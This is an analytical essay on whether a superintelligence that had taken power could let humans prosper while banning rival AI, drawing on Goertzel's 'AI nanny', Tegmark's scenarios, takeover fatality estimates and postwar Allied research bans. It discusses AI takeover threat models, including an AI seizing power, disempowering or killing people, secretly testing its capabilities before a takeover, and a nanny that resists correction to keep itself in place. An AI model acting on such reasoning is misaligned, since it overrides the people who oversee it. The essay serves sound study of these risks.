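# Could a superintelligence let humans prosper while forbidding them to build advanced AI?

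## What a selective ban on advanced AI would be

A selective ban on advanced AI is an imagined regime in which a superintelligence lets people live well, with good medicine and plenty of goods, but stops them from building another AI that could challenge it. The name is used here for convenience, and writers who have described such arrangements gave them other names. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel wrote of an "AI nanny" that would protect humanity for a limited time, and the physicist Max Tegmark wrote of a "gatekeeper" that interferes only as much as it must to prevent a second superintelligence. The idea raises the questions of whether an AI that had taken power could leave people prosperous without giving up too much, and whether it would have any reason to.

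### The parties and the motive

*How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1997) defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly surpasses even the most gifted people at nearly every kind of thinking, from original science to sound judgement and dealing with others. This breadth matters for a ban because an AI that surpassed people only in chemistry could not run a police force, while one that also had superior social skills might detect conspiracies as easily as technical faults. Bostrom left open what a superintelligence runs on, so a network of computers would qualify as well as a single machine.

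The ruling AI is the superintelligence, or group of superintelligences acting together, that holds power and enforces the ban. It is close to what *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) calls a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. Such an agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its territory.

The motive for a ban is to prevent a rival AI, meaning a new AI built by humans that could threaten the ruling one. Nate Soares points out in *But why would the AI kill us?* that people who have built one superintelligence could build another. The second might be a real opponent even if the people are not.

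In the comments under Soares's post, one reader objected that he assumes a single AI runs the world. Another replied that several competing AIs would very likely still coordinate to disempower humans, as colonial powers did while fighting each other, and so would look like one AI to humans. If this guess is wrong, a selective ban would be harder to maintain, because one dissenting AI could help people evade it.

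A misaligned AI has goals that go against what its developers intended. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* adds the condition that no other human group controls it. A ruling AI is not necessarily misaligned, since people might have built it to rule.

Compute is computing power. In AI training, the process that sets an AI's learned numbers, compute means the total number of arithmetic operations, which engineers count in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary of a report by over 100 experts, attributes AI's rapid recent progress to more compute, better algorithms, and larger and better datasets. Compute is the easiest of these for an enforcer to find because it requires factories and power lines.

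### Three ways to deal with people who might build a rival

An AI worried about rivals could kill the people who might build them. It could instead take away most modern industry (deindustrialization), so that nobody can make any advanced technology. Or it could forbid only the work that leads to a rival.

| Response | What it removes | What it leaves people | What the AI must keep doing afterwards |
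|---|---|---|---|
| Killing | The people | Nothing | Nothing, once it is sure that no one has survived |
| Deindustrialization | Power grids, factories, chip plants and most machinery | Life with simple tools, at a low level of technology | Watch for industry coming back and break it up |
| Selective ban | Independent chip-making, AI research and large stocks of compute in human hands | Modern comfort or better, apart from the forbidden work | Watch closely for small, hidden projects, and supply or permit everything else |

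Each row down the table lets people keep more and gives the AI more work. If everyone is dead, the AI has nobody to monitor. A village without electricity needs only occasional checks, because nobody could build a chip industry there unnoticed. A rich society full of engineers and machines needs constant monitoring. Much of the argument over selective bans is about whether that monitoring would use a noticeable share of a superintelligence's resources.

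*AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises the twelve futures in Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*, which include versions of all three responses. In "Conquerors", an AI decides that humans are a threat, a nuisance or a waste of resources and gets rid of them. In "Reversion", people return to a pre-technological society in the style of the Amish, although Conn's summary mentions no AI that forces them to. The gatekeeper scenario is the selective ban. Tegmark's "Zookeeper" scenario fits none of the three rows, but it illustrates that an AI could let people live without letting them live well. In it, an all-powerful AI keeps some humans around, who feel like zoo animals and lament their fate.

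The difference between the lower two rows came up in the comments under Soares's post. Soares agreed that he should not say "humanity will die" if he meant that humanity would stay confined to the solar system at a low level of technology, an outcome he considered improbable. The commenter replied that an AI could impose neither limit and give up little by doing so. On that view, deindustrializing people would be an odd choice for an AI willing to spare them, since it would give up little more by letting them keep their technology.

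### How far anyone can know

All of this is a thought experiment, argued over in essays, books and forum threads. No experiment tests it directly, because there is no ruling superintelligence to observe. Evidence about chips, surveillance or past bans on technology can inform parts of it, but the ruling AI's motives remain a matter of argument.

The probabilities in this literature are therefore personal guesses, and they differ widely. Redwood Research's notes, which warn at the outset that they are low-effort and the topic very speculative, estimate that if misaligned AIs took over, expected deaths would be around half of all living people, with about a 25% chance that everyone would die. The outcome depends heavily on whether the AIs would have even a slight motive to keep humans alive, either from their own preferences or because someone else would reward them for it. The notes put the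 chance of this at perhaps 85%, but a reader who found the basic argument reasonable could not go above 10 to 15%. Both figures concern only survival, and the chance that humans would survive and also live well has to be lower.

In *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares complain that people start from an outcome they would like and then make up reasons why an AI might want it too. They think people should start from what the AI wants and ask how it could get that with the fewest resources. People can easily make the same mistake when thinking about a selective ban. The complaint is weaker where people design the AI themselves, because they are then trying to build the outcome they would like.

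### One ordinary day

Some decades into a selective ban, a music teacher in a port city might go to a clinic in the morning, where a scan finds a small tumour. The clinic treats her for free with a drug that will clear it within the week. She lives in a large flat that she picked from several. At noon she takes a fast train to visit her daughter four hundred kilometres away, and reads a friend's unpublished novel on the way. A household robot has made dinner by the time she gets back, and afterwards she goes out to rehearse with her choir. She doesn't notice the ruling AI all day. Bostrom allowed for a singleton like this, which merely enforced certain background conditions and which people could hardly detect in their daily lives.

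Her brother notices the ban more. He used to design processors, and the plant that made them has closed. He is free to study mathematics or design bridges, but his workstation will not start a training run, and the local university no longer has a machine-learning department. Two years ago he and some old colleagues ordered parts for a small chip-etching rig. The parts never arrived. Instead, a machine came to the door, explained the rule and took away the drawings, with no further consequences.

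These details are invented, and a harsher regime might have treated the brother differently. The teacher's comfort also depends on chip production she never sees, since the scanner, the train and the robot all contain computers. Under a strict ban, the ruling AI or a plant it controls presumably makes those chips.

### Who wants the ban, and why it matters

Two very different histories could lead to the teacher's day. In one, an AI seizes power for purposes of its own, worries that humans will build a rival, and imposes the ban for its own safety. In the other, people worry that somebody will build a destructive AI, and they commission an AI to impose the ban for theirs. Goertzel's nanny belongs to the second history, and so does Tegmark's gatekeeper, which people create for the purpose. (Tegmark's list also includes "1984", in which a human-led surveillance state bans certain kinds of AI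 research permanently. No superintelligence is involved, so it falls outside both.)

An AI nanny and an AI that rules for its own safety might look the same to the people living under them, but they differ first in why people would be provided for. Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, proposes an AI with a mandate to help abolish disease, involuntary death and the scarcity of common goods. An AI that rules for its own safety has no such mandate. Its fear of rivals is a reason to restrain people, but it would need some other reason to feed them. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?*, say that humans would survive only by staying useful to the AI or because it cared about them in particular, and they consider the first impossible and the second unlikely.

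Even an AI that cared slightly about humans might provide very little for them. According to Redwood Research's notes, an AI with an extremely weak wish to keep humans alive might still boil the oceans and keep the survivors in a shelter, or scan their brains and run them as software. Expecting an AI to let humans prosper under a selective ban therefore requires a stronger assumption about its motives than expecting it to keep them alive.

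The main difficulty with the commissioned version is building an AI that is strong enough to police the world and reliably does what people asked. According to *Nanny AI*, an entry in the wiki of the forum LessWrong, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon suggested that a safe nanny would require solving most or all of the problems of "Friendly AI", meaning a superintelligence that people could trust to keep benevolent goals. Goertzel thinks the nanny would be much easier to build. If Muehlhauser and Salamon are right, people who could build the nanny would nearly be able to build the superintelligence they hoped to postpone.

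So an argument for one version may be worthless for the other. Proof that a superintelligence could monitor every laboratory on Earth with few resources would support both. Proof that people would vote for such a regime would matter a great deal to the case for the commissioned version but hardly at all to the case for the imposed one, which involves no vote. The commissioned version can also turn into the imposed one without outsiders noticing. Goertzel concedes that his "AI Nanny" might misinterpret its goals, including the goal of staying open to correction. A commissioned AI that did so would have strong reason to keep enforcing the ban to protect itself.

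### The four working parts

No matter who wants the ban, it needs a list of forbidden things, a supply of goods, a system of policing, and a rule for deciding whether to end it. Goertzel's sketch of the nanny has all four, although he offers it as a simplified picture of a class of systems rather than a design.

The list of forbidden technologies sets the limits of permitted work. Goertzel's version is broad, requiring the AI to prevent technologies that would threaten its ability to carry out its other goals. Taken literally, this covers much more than AI, including a new weapon or a way to blind the AI's cameras. A narrower list would leave people freer but put the AI at greater risk. The list also doesn't have to forbid all AI. In the gatekeeper scenario, helper robots with slightly less than human intelligence are common, so some AI research is allowed and somebody has to decide how capable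 an AI can be before it is forbidden.

The ban is selective because people are still supplied with other goods. The ruling AI may hand these out itself, or it may leave farms, hospitals and most factories in human hands and provide only what people can no longer make. Goertzel's list of things that should cease to be scarce includes food, water, housing and computers. Computers are ordinary household goods, but a rival AI could run on a large number of them. Supplying them therefore conflicts with the ban, and a workable ban has to specify what kind of computer a person may own and which uses it must block.

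Policing means noticing forbidden work, judging whether it is dangerous, and stopping it in time. Goertzel's AI nanny would have worldwide surveillance, online and in the physical world, and a massive contingent of robots. The policing never ends, unlike a pivotal act, which is a single large action, taken with a powerful AI, that ends the danger of others building a destructive one. The policing is meant to prevent a breakout, in which people build a rival before the ruling AI stops them. Missing such a project could remove the ruling AI from power, which is far worse for it than wrongly closing a chemist's laboratory. An AI that cares only about its own safety will therefore tolerate many false alarms, but a commissioned one should tolerate fewer, because the chemist is one of the people it works for.

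The scenarios also differ on when the ban would end. Goertzel's nanny must hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a figure he calls somewhat arbitrary. In a later paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity Until It's Better Understood?*, he allows that the nanny might only delay the Singularity, the arrival of dramatically superhuman intelligence, until people know how to bring it about well, or might prevent it forever. The gatekeeper scenario has no end date. An AI that imposed the ban in its own interest would have no reason to set one either, though it might relax the rules if it became so advanced that nothing humans built could hurt it.

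## Deindustrialization compared with a selective ban

An AI could avoid having to sort permitted work from forbidden work by removing the industry that both depend on. Factories that make advanced chips need very pure materials, a large and steady supply of electricity, and extremely precise machines. Those machines contain chips themselves, so a society that had lost its last chip plant could not simply build another. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, describes the supply chain for the best graphics processors (GPUs), on which most large AIs run, as one of the most complicated ever created. Only a few firms can do each step, the steps take place in different parts of the world, and much of the necessary knowledge exists only in the minds of engineers who learned it on the job. GPUs last about five to seven years, so even a hidden stockpile would wear out with use, although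 unused chips would probably last longer.

Deindustrialization would give the AI a wide margin of safety, since no workshop could equip a secret AI laboratory. But it would also remove the industries that keep most people alive.

### The cost in lives

The best numbers are for fertilizer. Crops need nitrogen in a form they can absorb. The Haber–Bosch process supplies it by making ammonia from nitrogen in the air and hydrogen, which usually comes from natural gas. The reaction needs high pressure and heat, so it requires thick steel vessels, large compressors and a reliable supply of gas. Erisman et al. (2008) estimate that nitrogen fertilizer fed 44% of the world's people in 2000 and 48% in 2008. According to Our World in Data's *How many people does synthetic fertilizer feed*, it now supports about half of the world's population, or some four billion people.

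That is an estimate of how many people the extra food supports, and the number who would die without it could be lower or higher. Erisman et al. assumed that, without synthetic nitrogen, other improvements would still have raised farm productivity by 20% between 1950 and 2000. People could reduce the deaths by eating less meat, which would save some grain, and by returning more manure to the fields. But deindustrialization would also remove tractors, irrigation pumps and freight trains, and with them many of the other improvements. In 1900, before synthetic ammonia, the world had about 1.6 billion people, even with railways and steamships. Four billion deaths is probably the right order of magnitude, but it isn't an upper limit.

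Other losses would do harm sooner than a bad harvest, which takes months to become a famine. People with type 1 diabetes die within weeks without insulin, which is made in a few specialised factories and has to be kept cold. Surgeons would lose anaesthetics and sterile supplies, and antibiotics would run out. City waterworks rely on electric pumps and usually on chlorine, and when they stop, people drink from rivers that also carry their sewage. More than half of people live in towns and cities, which store little food and depend on lorries, trains and ships to bring more. A city without transport or clean water would be in trouble within days.

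An AI that only aimed to stop chip-making could kill billions without wanting anyone dead, because the crude method would be to cut the power grid and wreck the heavy factories. To avoid those deaths, it would have to keep ammonia plants, waterworks and drug factories running, or run substitutes, and carry food to the cities. It could also deindustrialize slowly. One commenter on the AI Impacts essay suggests, half in jest, that AIs are already extinguishing people gently by making life so engaging that they stop having children. A ruling AI might feed everyone for a century or two while the population fell to a number that simple farms can support. But for all that time it would be supplying modern goods and guarding modern plants, which is most of what a selective ban requires.

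### How long people would take to rebuild

Unlike the engineers of 1800, people would know that computers are possible, and many would own books that explain how computers work. Ruined cities would hold large amounts of refined metal, although the most easily mined coal and ore are already gone. These advantages should make a second industrial revolution faster than the first, though nobody knows by how much. The first took about two centuries to get from good steam engines to the microchip.

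How long deindustrialization would hold back a rival AI depends largely on how much practical skill books leave out. AI Impacts notes that even rich organizations have found it hard to copy the localized expertise of chip-makers, and those organizations could buy the equipment and hire experienced staff. After a collapse, the engineers would be busy growing food, and most would die without training a successor. Their grandchildren would inherit the textbooks but would have to recover the skills by trial and error, first for steel and machine tools and only much later for chips. This would probably delay a rival AI for several generations but not forever, so the superintelligence would still have to break up new industry every so often.

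### An AI that still needs the factories

A superintelligence that took power soon after people built it would depend on human industry. It would need new processors every few years and electricity from a grid that people operate and repair. AI Impacts concludes that an AI that killed everyone at that point would probably doom itself. The argument applies at least as well to deindustrialization, because it would destroy the machines that killing everyone would leave intact.

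The essay considers several ways around this problem. The AI might work out how to run the whole supply chain alone, but its future would then depend on skills it had never tested. If it tested them first, people could notice it making semiconductors or maintaining its own grid much more easily than they could notice it lying about its goals. It might persuade or enslave the workers it needs, but they are numerous and spread over many countries. It might also not care whether it survived, but the essay argues that it would then have less reason to seize power.

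One commenter complains that the essay never treats these problems as ones the AI would try to solve, and so misses obvious partial remedies. This seems fair. The AI needs to run its test in secret only before it takes power. Afterwards it can practise openly for as long as it likes, with human engineers to teach it. It could also deindustrialize most of the world and keep one region of chip plants for itself. If people worked there, they would be the people most able to build a rival, so the AI would have to police them closely. If robots did the work, the AI would no longer need human industry at all. A new ruling AI that depends on human industry therefore has a good reason to leave it alone for years, perhaps decades, until its own robots can make everything it needs.

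### Germany and the pastoral state

No conqueror has deindustrialized the whole world, but the Allies considered something like it for Germany. In 1944 Henry Morgenthau, the US Treasury secretary, proposed removing or destroying the industry of the Ruhr, Germany's main coal and steel region. The aim stated at the Quebec Conference that September was to make Germany "principally agricultural and pastoral". Former US president Herbert Hoover traced what became of the idea in a report to President Truman, printed in full in the *Military government weekly information bulletin* (1947) of OMGUS, the American military government in Germany. The idea partly survived in the 1945 orders for the American zone, but the British did not accept it, and by 1946 a compromise that set a permitted level for each industry had replaced it.

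The four occupying powers agreed this level-of-industry plan in March 1946, and OMGUS's *A year of Potsdam*, a report on the occupation's first year, reprints it. The plan left Germany the capacity to make 7.5 million tons of steel a year but forbade it to make more than 5.8 million. According to Time, this was about a quarter of the pre-war level and a compromise between a Soviet figure of 3 million tons and a British one of 12 million. The powers meant to eliminate some industries, including ball bearings, aluminium, synthetic rubber and radio transmitters. *United States Political Adviser for Germany (Murphy) to the Secretary of State* (1946) reports that they also capped electrical capacity at 9 million kilowatts. Car production was to fall to 10% of its 1936 level, and basic chemicals, including the chlorine that waterworks use, to 40%.

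This plan was much milder than turning Germany into a pastoral state. The planners wanted Germans to live about as well as the European average, and expected total output of 70 to 75% of the 1936 level. But they still faced the fertilizer problem. Ammonia is the starting point for most military explosives as well as for nitrogen fertilizer, so the plan listed synthetic ammonia among the industries to eliminate, but let the plants run until Germany could import enough nitrogen and pay for it.

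Hoover thought that Germany could never support itself under the plan. In 1936 it had grown about 85% of its own food, with heavy use of fertilizer. The loss of its eastern farmland cut this to about 64%, for a larger population. The plan would eventually cut nitrogen production to under 200,000 tons a year, although the surviving plants could make about 700,000, enough for Germany's own fields and for large exports. Hoover expected German farms to supply less than 60% of what even an austere diet required. Germany would have to buy the rest abroad, but 60 to 70% of its peacetime exports had come from the heavy industries that the plan was closing. Meanwhile, American and British taxpayers were paying nearly $600 million a year to prevent starvation in their two zones.

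In his best-known sentence, Hoover wrote that Germany could not become a pastoral state "unless we exterminate or move 25,000,000 people out of it". He was comparing population densities. Removing that many people from a population he put at 71 million by 1949 would have left Germany about as crowded as France. People sometimes misreport this as a forecast that 25 million Germans would starve. The figure is a rough guide to how many people an industrial country can hold beyond what its farms support. Hoover was arguing for a change of policy and had no reason to make the number small, but it is still only about a third of the population. The fertilizer estimates suggest a larger share for the whole world, which cannot import food or send its people elsewhere.

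Britain and the United States relaxed the limits seventeen months after the first plan. The *Revised Plan for Level of Industry in the Anglo-American Zones* (1947), published in the document archive GHDI, raised the steel limit to 10.7 million tons for their two zones alone and restored the chemical industry to roughly its 1936 capacity. According to its preamble, neither the two zones nor Germany as a whole could regain economic health under the old plan, and Europe could not recover without German production. The preamble attributes the old plan's problems to assumptions that had failed, above all that the four zones would trade as one country. The revised plan also states that the old steel limit would not have supported even the low level of industry that the first plan had intended.

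Postwar Germany is a poor test of how deindustrialization works on its own. Bombing, refugees and closed zone borders had already crippled the economy, so we can't tell how much of the hunger the limits on industry caused. It is better evidence about who pays for such a policy. The limits failed because the occupiers felt obliged to pay to feed the people they were impoverishing. A ruling AI would take on that expense only if it cared whether people ate. If it didn't, deindustrialization would be little burden to it, and Hoover's argument would give it no reason to stop.

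Hoover's own proposal looks much more like a selective ban. He wanted to free German industry but abolish the army, navy and arms factories for "a generation or two", until military know-how had faded, with a control commission watching the rest. He thought some forty intelligent inspectors could make sure that no factory was producing arms. He reasoned that almost any industry can serve a modern war, but only if there is an army to use what it makes, and armies are hard to hide. An AI worried about rivals could not rely on this so easily, because a rival AI might at first need only a building full of processors that looks like any other data centre.

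### Narrower bans on research

The Allies also tried to forbid particular kinds of science while leaving the rest alone, which is closer to what a ruling AI would have to do. The Allied Control Council, their joint governing body in Germany, issued *Law No. 25* (1946), which separated fundamental research from applied research, meaning the work of turning knowledge into devices, up to the stage of a pilot plant. The law banned applied research in the fields on one schedule and required written permission from the zone commander for applied research in the fields on a second. The first schedule began with applied nuclear physics and also included aerodynamics, rockets, jet engines, gas turbines and ship construction.

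Fundamental research stayed legal unless it was mainly military or needed installations large or specialised enough to be valuable for military work. OMGUS reasoned that nobody could control fundamental research effectively and that it was not yet dangerous in the laboratory, so the controls concentrated on the step from laboratory to factory. This left most German science free, but it barred engineers from working on gas turbines, which can drive generators as well as aeroplanes, even for peaceful purposes.

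The checks relied mostly on paperwork. Under the law, the Allied Control Council required every authorized laboratory to report on its work every four months, in enough detail for a competent reader to verify the results, and to report once a year in plainer language. Laboratories also had to register their technical staff and give the zone commander accounts and equipment lists on request, and inspectors could visit. A scientist who broke the law risked up to five years in prison or one to fifteen years of hard labour, and in serious cases hard labour for life or the death penalty.

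Laboratories in the American zone filed these reports, and the CIA's *Research Establishments* catalogues a complete set for 1946 to 1948. At least one director, Robert Havemann of the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Physical Chemistry, lost his post over the law. He had refused to cooperate with the research control office, according to Archivportal-D's record of his dismissal, *Mitteilung der Entlassung von Professor Dr. Robert Havemann*. The officials who received the reports may not have understood them, a problem that a superintelligence, at least, would not have. Edelstein (1948), in *Science as Reparations*, complained that the military officials approving research projects in the American zone had a "not excessive" understanding of science.

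Japan's occupiers went further with aircraft. In November 1945 the office of General Douglas MacArthur, the Supreme Commander for the Allied Powers (SCAP), ordered the Japanese government to ban research, experiments and teaching in aerodynamics. The order also covered working models (SCAP, 1945). SCAP later replaced these provisions with a ban on making, owning, designing or flying aircraft, which allowed for specific exceptions. It restricted electronics less. That December it let the Electrotechnical Laboratory reopen on condition that it report every month and avoid television, radar countermeasures and several other subjects. In 1949 SCAP replaced the reporting rules with an order titled "Annual Report of Research" (SCAP, 1949), which suggests that supervision had loosened.

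American troops destroyed Japan's cyclotrons, machines that accelerate particles for nuclear physics research, in November 1945. The Nelson Evening Mail's *Destruction of Cyclotrons* (1945) reports that MacArthur's headquarters denied making the decision and attributed it to a higher authority. A year later the Americans proposed more lenient rules. Their proposal, the State–War–Navy Coordinating Committee's *Appendix "B" of SWNCC 52/23 as Approved December 6* (1946), copied the German test almost word for word. It would let Japanese physicists do fundamental research that didn't require an installation with military uses. Tanaka, in *Burgeoning of Special U.S.-Japan Relations with Nuclear Energy*, attributes this leniency to the policy in Germany and to the talks on nuclear control then under way at the United Nations.

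Australia objected. Its cable, *Department of External Affairs to Embassy in Washington* (1946), argues that it is unrealistic to separate peaceful from warlike aims in fundamental research, and that limits based on the size of an installation would soon lose their value because new discoveries would lead to less elaborate methods. A limit on how much computing power people may own has the same weakness, since better methods let the same computers produce a more capable AI. Australia's view prevailed on 30 January 1947, when the Far Eastern Commission, in which the Allies set policy for Japan, unanimously banned all research on atomic energy, fundamental or applied. The ban, whose text is in *Embassy in Washington to Department of External Affairs* (1947), made one exception, which let the occupiers approve the refining of radioactive materials for uses such as medical radium.

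Controls of this kind can spread beyond the dangerous work. The occupiers also restricted Japanese studies of the atomic bombs' effects on victims, though these studies could have helped doctors treat people who were still dying and would not have taught anyone how to build a bomb. According to the Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *Documenting Hiroshima of 1945*, the occupiers provisionally allowed field surveys for some months in 1946 but still denied Japanese researchers the freedom to publish. A collection of the papers came out only in 1953, after the occupation had ended.

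### How the bans ended

The narrow bans outlasted the industrial limits. In the occupation instrument printed in the Federal Register (1949), the Allies still reserved control over German scientific research and civil aviation, and West Germany began a civil nuclear programme only after it regained sovereignty in 1955. Japan's aviation ban lasted for the whole occupation, as The Japan Times' *Up up and away* (2007) recounts, and its nuclear ban also lapsed when the country regained sovereignty in 1952. New Zealand's government wanted the peace treaty to forbid aeronautical industry and research permanently, according to a policy paper held by the National Library of New Zealand, but the treaty did not do so.

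Part of the explanation is surely that narrow bans cost the occupiers little. Banning rocket research did not make it harder for Germans and Japanese to feed themselves, so it left no shortfall for taxpayers to cover. None of the bans ended because scientists had evaded it. This is mildly encouraging evidence that a selective ban could be both humane and effective, but seven years is very short compared with the centuries such a ban might have to last, and the occupiers may have missed work that nobody later admitted to.

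Japan's aircraft industry later recovered, which weakens the idea that skills fade. It restarted in 1952 with contracts to repair American military planes, then built American fighters under licence, beginning with the F-86. Japan Aerospace's *The history of aerospace in Japan* claims that the industry has fully reacquired the technology. An industry's own history may flatter it, but Japan plainly did learn to build aircraft again. However, it had foreign designs and customers to learn from. If a ruling AI forbade chip-making everywhere, no other country would have the skills to pass on.

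The bans ended mainly because the occupiers were rivals, and each soon wanted the occupied countries on its side. Edelstein, who had advised the US secretary of state on reparations, saw this happen in German science. The Americans and British competed with the Soviet Union to recruit German scientists, often checking their Nazi pasts only casually. The Soviets gave scientists in their zone money, equipment and privileges, and according to the physicist Werner Heisenberg offered atomic experts six thousand rubles a month. In the American zone, a major pre-war research institution was being used as an officers' club. Edelstein saw that the United States could either help revive a science it had meant to disarm, or let the scientists' skills go to waste while the Soviet Union used its share. The same rivalry led to Japanese workshops repairing American warplanes in 1952.

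A single ruling AI would have no such competitor and would not need human allies, so it would not face this pressure to relax the ban. If several AIs shared power and then became rivals, occupied Germany would be a much closer precedent. Each AI might then find human engineers useful and offer them laboratories that the AIs had agreed to close.

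## The AI nanny, which supplies abundance and blocks rival technology

Herbert Hoover thought that some forty inspectors could keep Germany disarmed while its factories ran freely. Ben Goertzel proposed that an AI do something similar for the whole world, leaving most technology free and holding back the most dangerous kinds. He doubted that human inspectors could manage it, because regulators are slow and he thought they were falling further behind as technology sped up.

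Goertzel reached the idea by rejecting the alternatives. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had recommended "fine-grained relinquishment", which means giving up only the most dangerous lines of research. This is close to a selective ban with nobody to enforce it, and Kurzweil admitted that it would be hard to decide how narrow the restrictions should be. The writers Bill Joy and Bill McKibben wanted people to give up much more, but Goertzel saw no way to make every country comply. If the United States stopped work on AI, he expected China and Russia to treat it as an opportunity. Yudkowsky hoped to build a Friendly AI first, but Goertzel thought that nobody had any idea how to do that. An AI of limited intelligence, in charge for a limited time, seemed to him the best remaining option. He called the nanny odious, but said the same of government, which he also considered necessary.

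### The machine and its instructions

The nanny is meant to be only mildly smarter than people, but Goertzel suggests it might be as far above humans as humans are above apes, which is a very large gap. A nanny that far ahead would probably count as a superintelligence by Bostrom's definition. It differs from the AI Yudkowsky had in mind mainly because it is supposed to stay near that level.

The AI nanny would control ordinary service robots, robot factories, self-driving cars and the automation systems of homes and offices. People would use most of these every day anyway, so the nanny would need few machines just for policing. For example, it could let a chemist's car take her to work but not to a hidden laboratory.

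Goertzel's AI nanny would have an explicit list of seven goals and would choose the actions that it calculated would best achieve them. Two goals strongly inhibit it from changing its goals or rapidly changing its own intelligence. Two more let people restrain it, by making it very reluctant to do anything that a strong majority would oppose if they knew about it in advance, and by requiring it to listen to thoughtful people who suggest that it has misunderstood its goals. Another limits its rule to 200 years. The remaining two together create a selective ban on technology, by telling the nanny to end disease, involuntary death and scarcity and to block technologies that threaten its other goals.

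The majority rule resembles democracy but involves no vote. The nanny has to predict whether most people would accept an action, and if it predicts that they would, it can act without telling them. The rule also does little for minorities. If nine people in ten were happy for the nanny to close the last private chip laboratories, the rule would not protect the engineers who worked there.

Because the nanny's self-improvement is limited, it would probably have to forbid more as people learned more. It has to stay near its starting level for up to two centuries while human science advances. An AI that could improve itself freely might soon be so far ahead that nothing people built would threaten it.

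### Plenty of everything, including computers

Goertzel's list of goods to make plentiful includes computers, and enough of them could run a rival AI. The mandate to end scarcity would still fit with the ban if it meant giving everyone as much computing power as one person can use. Someone who writes, plays games and edits films needs one good machine. But people can pool their machines. A reader commenting on the essay estimated that the world already had a billion mobile devices doing a billion operations a second each, and a hundred million personal computers doing ten billion each. Together they would do two billion billion operations a second, or about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP over a year, which is roughly what developers used to train some of the leading AI models of 2023 and 2024. In practice, nobody could have trained such a model this way, because home internet connections are far too slow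 and most of the machines would have spent their time waiting for data. But today's devices are much faster than those of 2011, and a nanny that gave everyone a better one would have to stop people from combining them.

It could do this by controlling the software, or by doing the heavy computing itself and sending people the results. Either way, people would have plenty of computing without full control of a computer. Goertzel doesn't choose between these methods or rank the nanny's goals. An AI that weighed those goals by their effects would usually favour the ban, since a rival could block every goal, while a shortage of computers would set back only one.

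The handover makes the ban even harder to enforce. The nanny needs a more intelligent AI to hand over to by the end of the 200 years, and Goertzel wants people to spend that time working out what kind it should be. They would be studying the technology the nanny is instructed to prevent, so it would have to make an exception for research on its successor, perhaps by allowing theory and small experiments or by licensing a few projects. Anyone who wanted to build a rival could then pass the work off as research on the successor.

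### Five premises

Goertzel bases his argument on four factual premises, which he considers likely but not certain, and one moral premise.

Goertzel begins by claiming that halting the exponential advance of technology is impracticable. He presumably means that existing institutions cannot do it, since the nanny is supposed to restrain that advance. The occupations of Germany and Japan are mixed evidence for this, because the controls on research held only in defeated countries, and only until the occupiers became rivals. Goertzel expects the same kind of competition to defeat a voluntary ban.

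He also claims that individuals and small groups can do more and more damage with less intelligence and fewer resources. He asks readers to imagine a few hundred brilliant, disaffected young scientists joining forces with terrorists. His claim is more convincing for technologies that people can copy than for those that somebody has to invent. The best AI chips are so hard to make that a small group could not easily be the first to build an AI that threatened the nanny, so the claim is weak at the start of the nanny's rule. It becomes much stronger over two centuries, because the cost of reaching any given level of AI should fall a long way while the nanny's own level would hardly rise.

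Another premise is that humans will become less and less able to monitor technology and stop disasters, but Goertzel himself weakens it. When critics tell him that worldwide surveillance is too hard to build, he replies that surveillance technology is advancing very fast, and cites David Brin's book *The Transparent Society* for the view that everyone will soon be able to see what everyone else is doing. If so, human governments would have this technology too. They might not understand what they saw, but AIs much weaker than the nanny could help them interpret it. A government that watched everyone might be no better than the nanny, and could easily be worse, but Goertzel still needs to show that it would fail to stop disasters.

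The argument depends most on his claim that a nanny would be much easier to build than an AI that could reliably bring about a good Singularity. Muehlhauser and Salamon dispute this claim. If it is wrong, people have little reason to build the nanny instead of the better AI.

The moral premise is that a permanent or very long ban on new technologies is undesirable. Two hundred years, or seven or eight generations, already seems very long. One critic asked what would happen if people learned to build a safe superintelligence after only twenty years. Goertzel accepts that they would have to wait another 180, but says nobody will die in the meantime and everyone will have a good time if the nanny is working well. His term limit therefore relies on the nanny's medicine, because without a cure for ageing, the people alive when the ban began would die before it ended.

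If the hard problems remain unsolved after 200 years, Goertzel suggests relaunching the nanny for another couple of centuries, or launching it with a better condition for ceding control. Enough renewals would amount to the permanent ban he rejects. The 2012 paper *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* allows for a permanent nanny, but in answer to a different question. The philosopher David Chalmers had suggested that if no Singularity came in the next few centuries, the most likely reason would be that humans or human-level AIs had abandoned the effort. Goertzel offers the nanny as one plausible way for that to happen. This need not contradict the moral premise, because he can think a permanent nanny plausible without wanting one.

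### Objections and replies

Some critics told Goertzel that a nanny would require a world government, and he more or less agrees. He sees two ways to get the necessary power. Some group could build and install the nanny without asking anyone, or the most powerful governments could cooperate more closely than they do now. He expects cooperation to become easier as leaders recognize the dangers. The first route complicates the distinction between commissioned and imposed bans, because the group would be commissioning a ban for itself and imposing it on everyone else.

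Others asked how anyone could trust the builders, who might secretly program the nanny to obey only them. Goertzel answers that people who suspected this would probably capture and torture the builders to get the password, which gives the builders a good reason not to have one. This reply is weak because the nanny's surveillance and robots could protect its masters from everybody once it was running, so the threat would mostly encourage them to finish quickly. His other suggestion, an open and democratic international project, is better. But one reader pointed out under the essay that somebody else may be building an AI at the same time, and the nanny won't necessarily be the most powerful. An international project would worsen this problem, because a careful project is likely to be slower than a reckless private one.

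The nanny might also misread its goals. Goertzel admits that this has no perfect solution, and when asked what would happen if somebody noticed a fatal flaw just after the launch, he replies, "Oops." He would want to get a feel for how the nanny behaved before giving it too much power. Such a trial could find simple mistakes, but because people could still switch the nanny off, it could not show how the nanny would behave once they no longer could.

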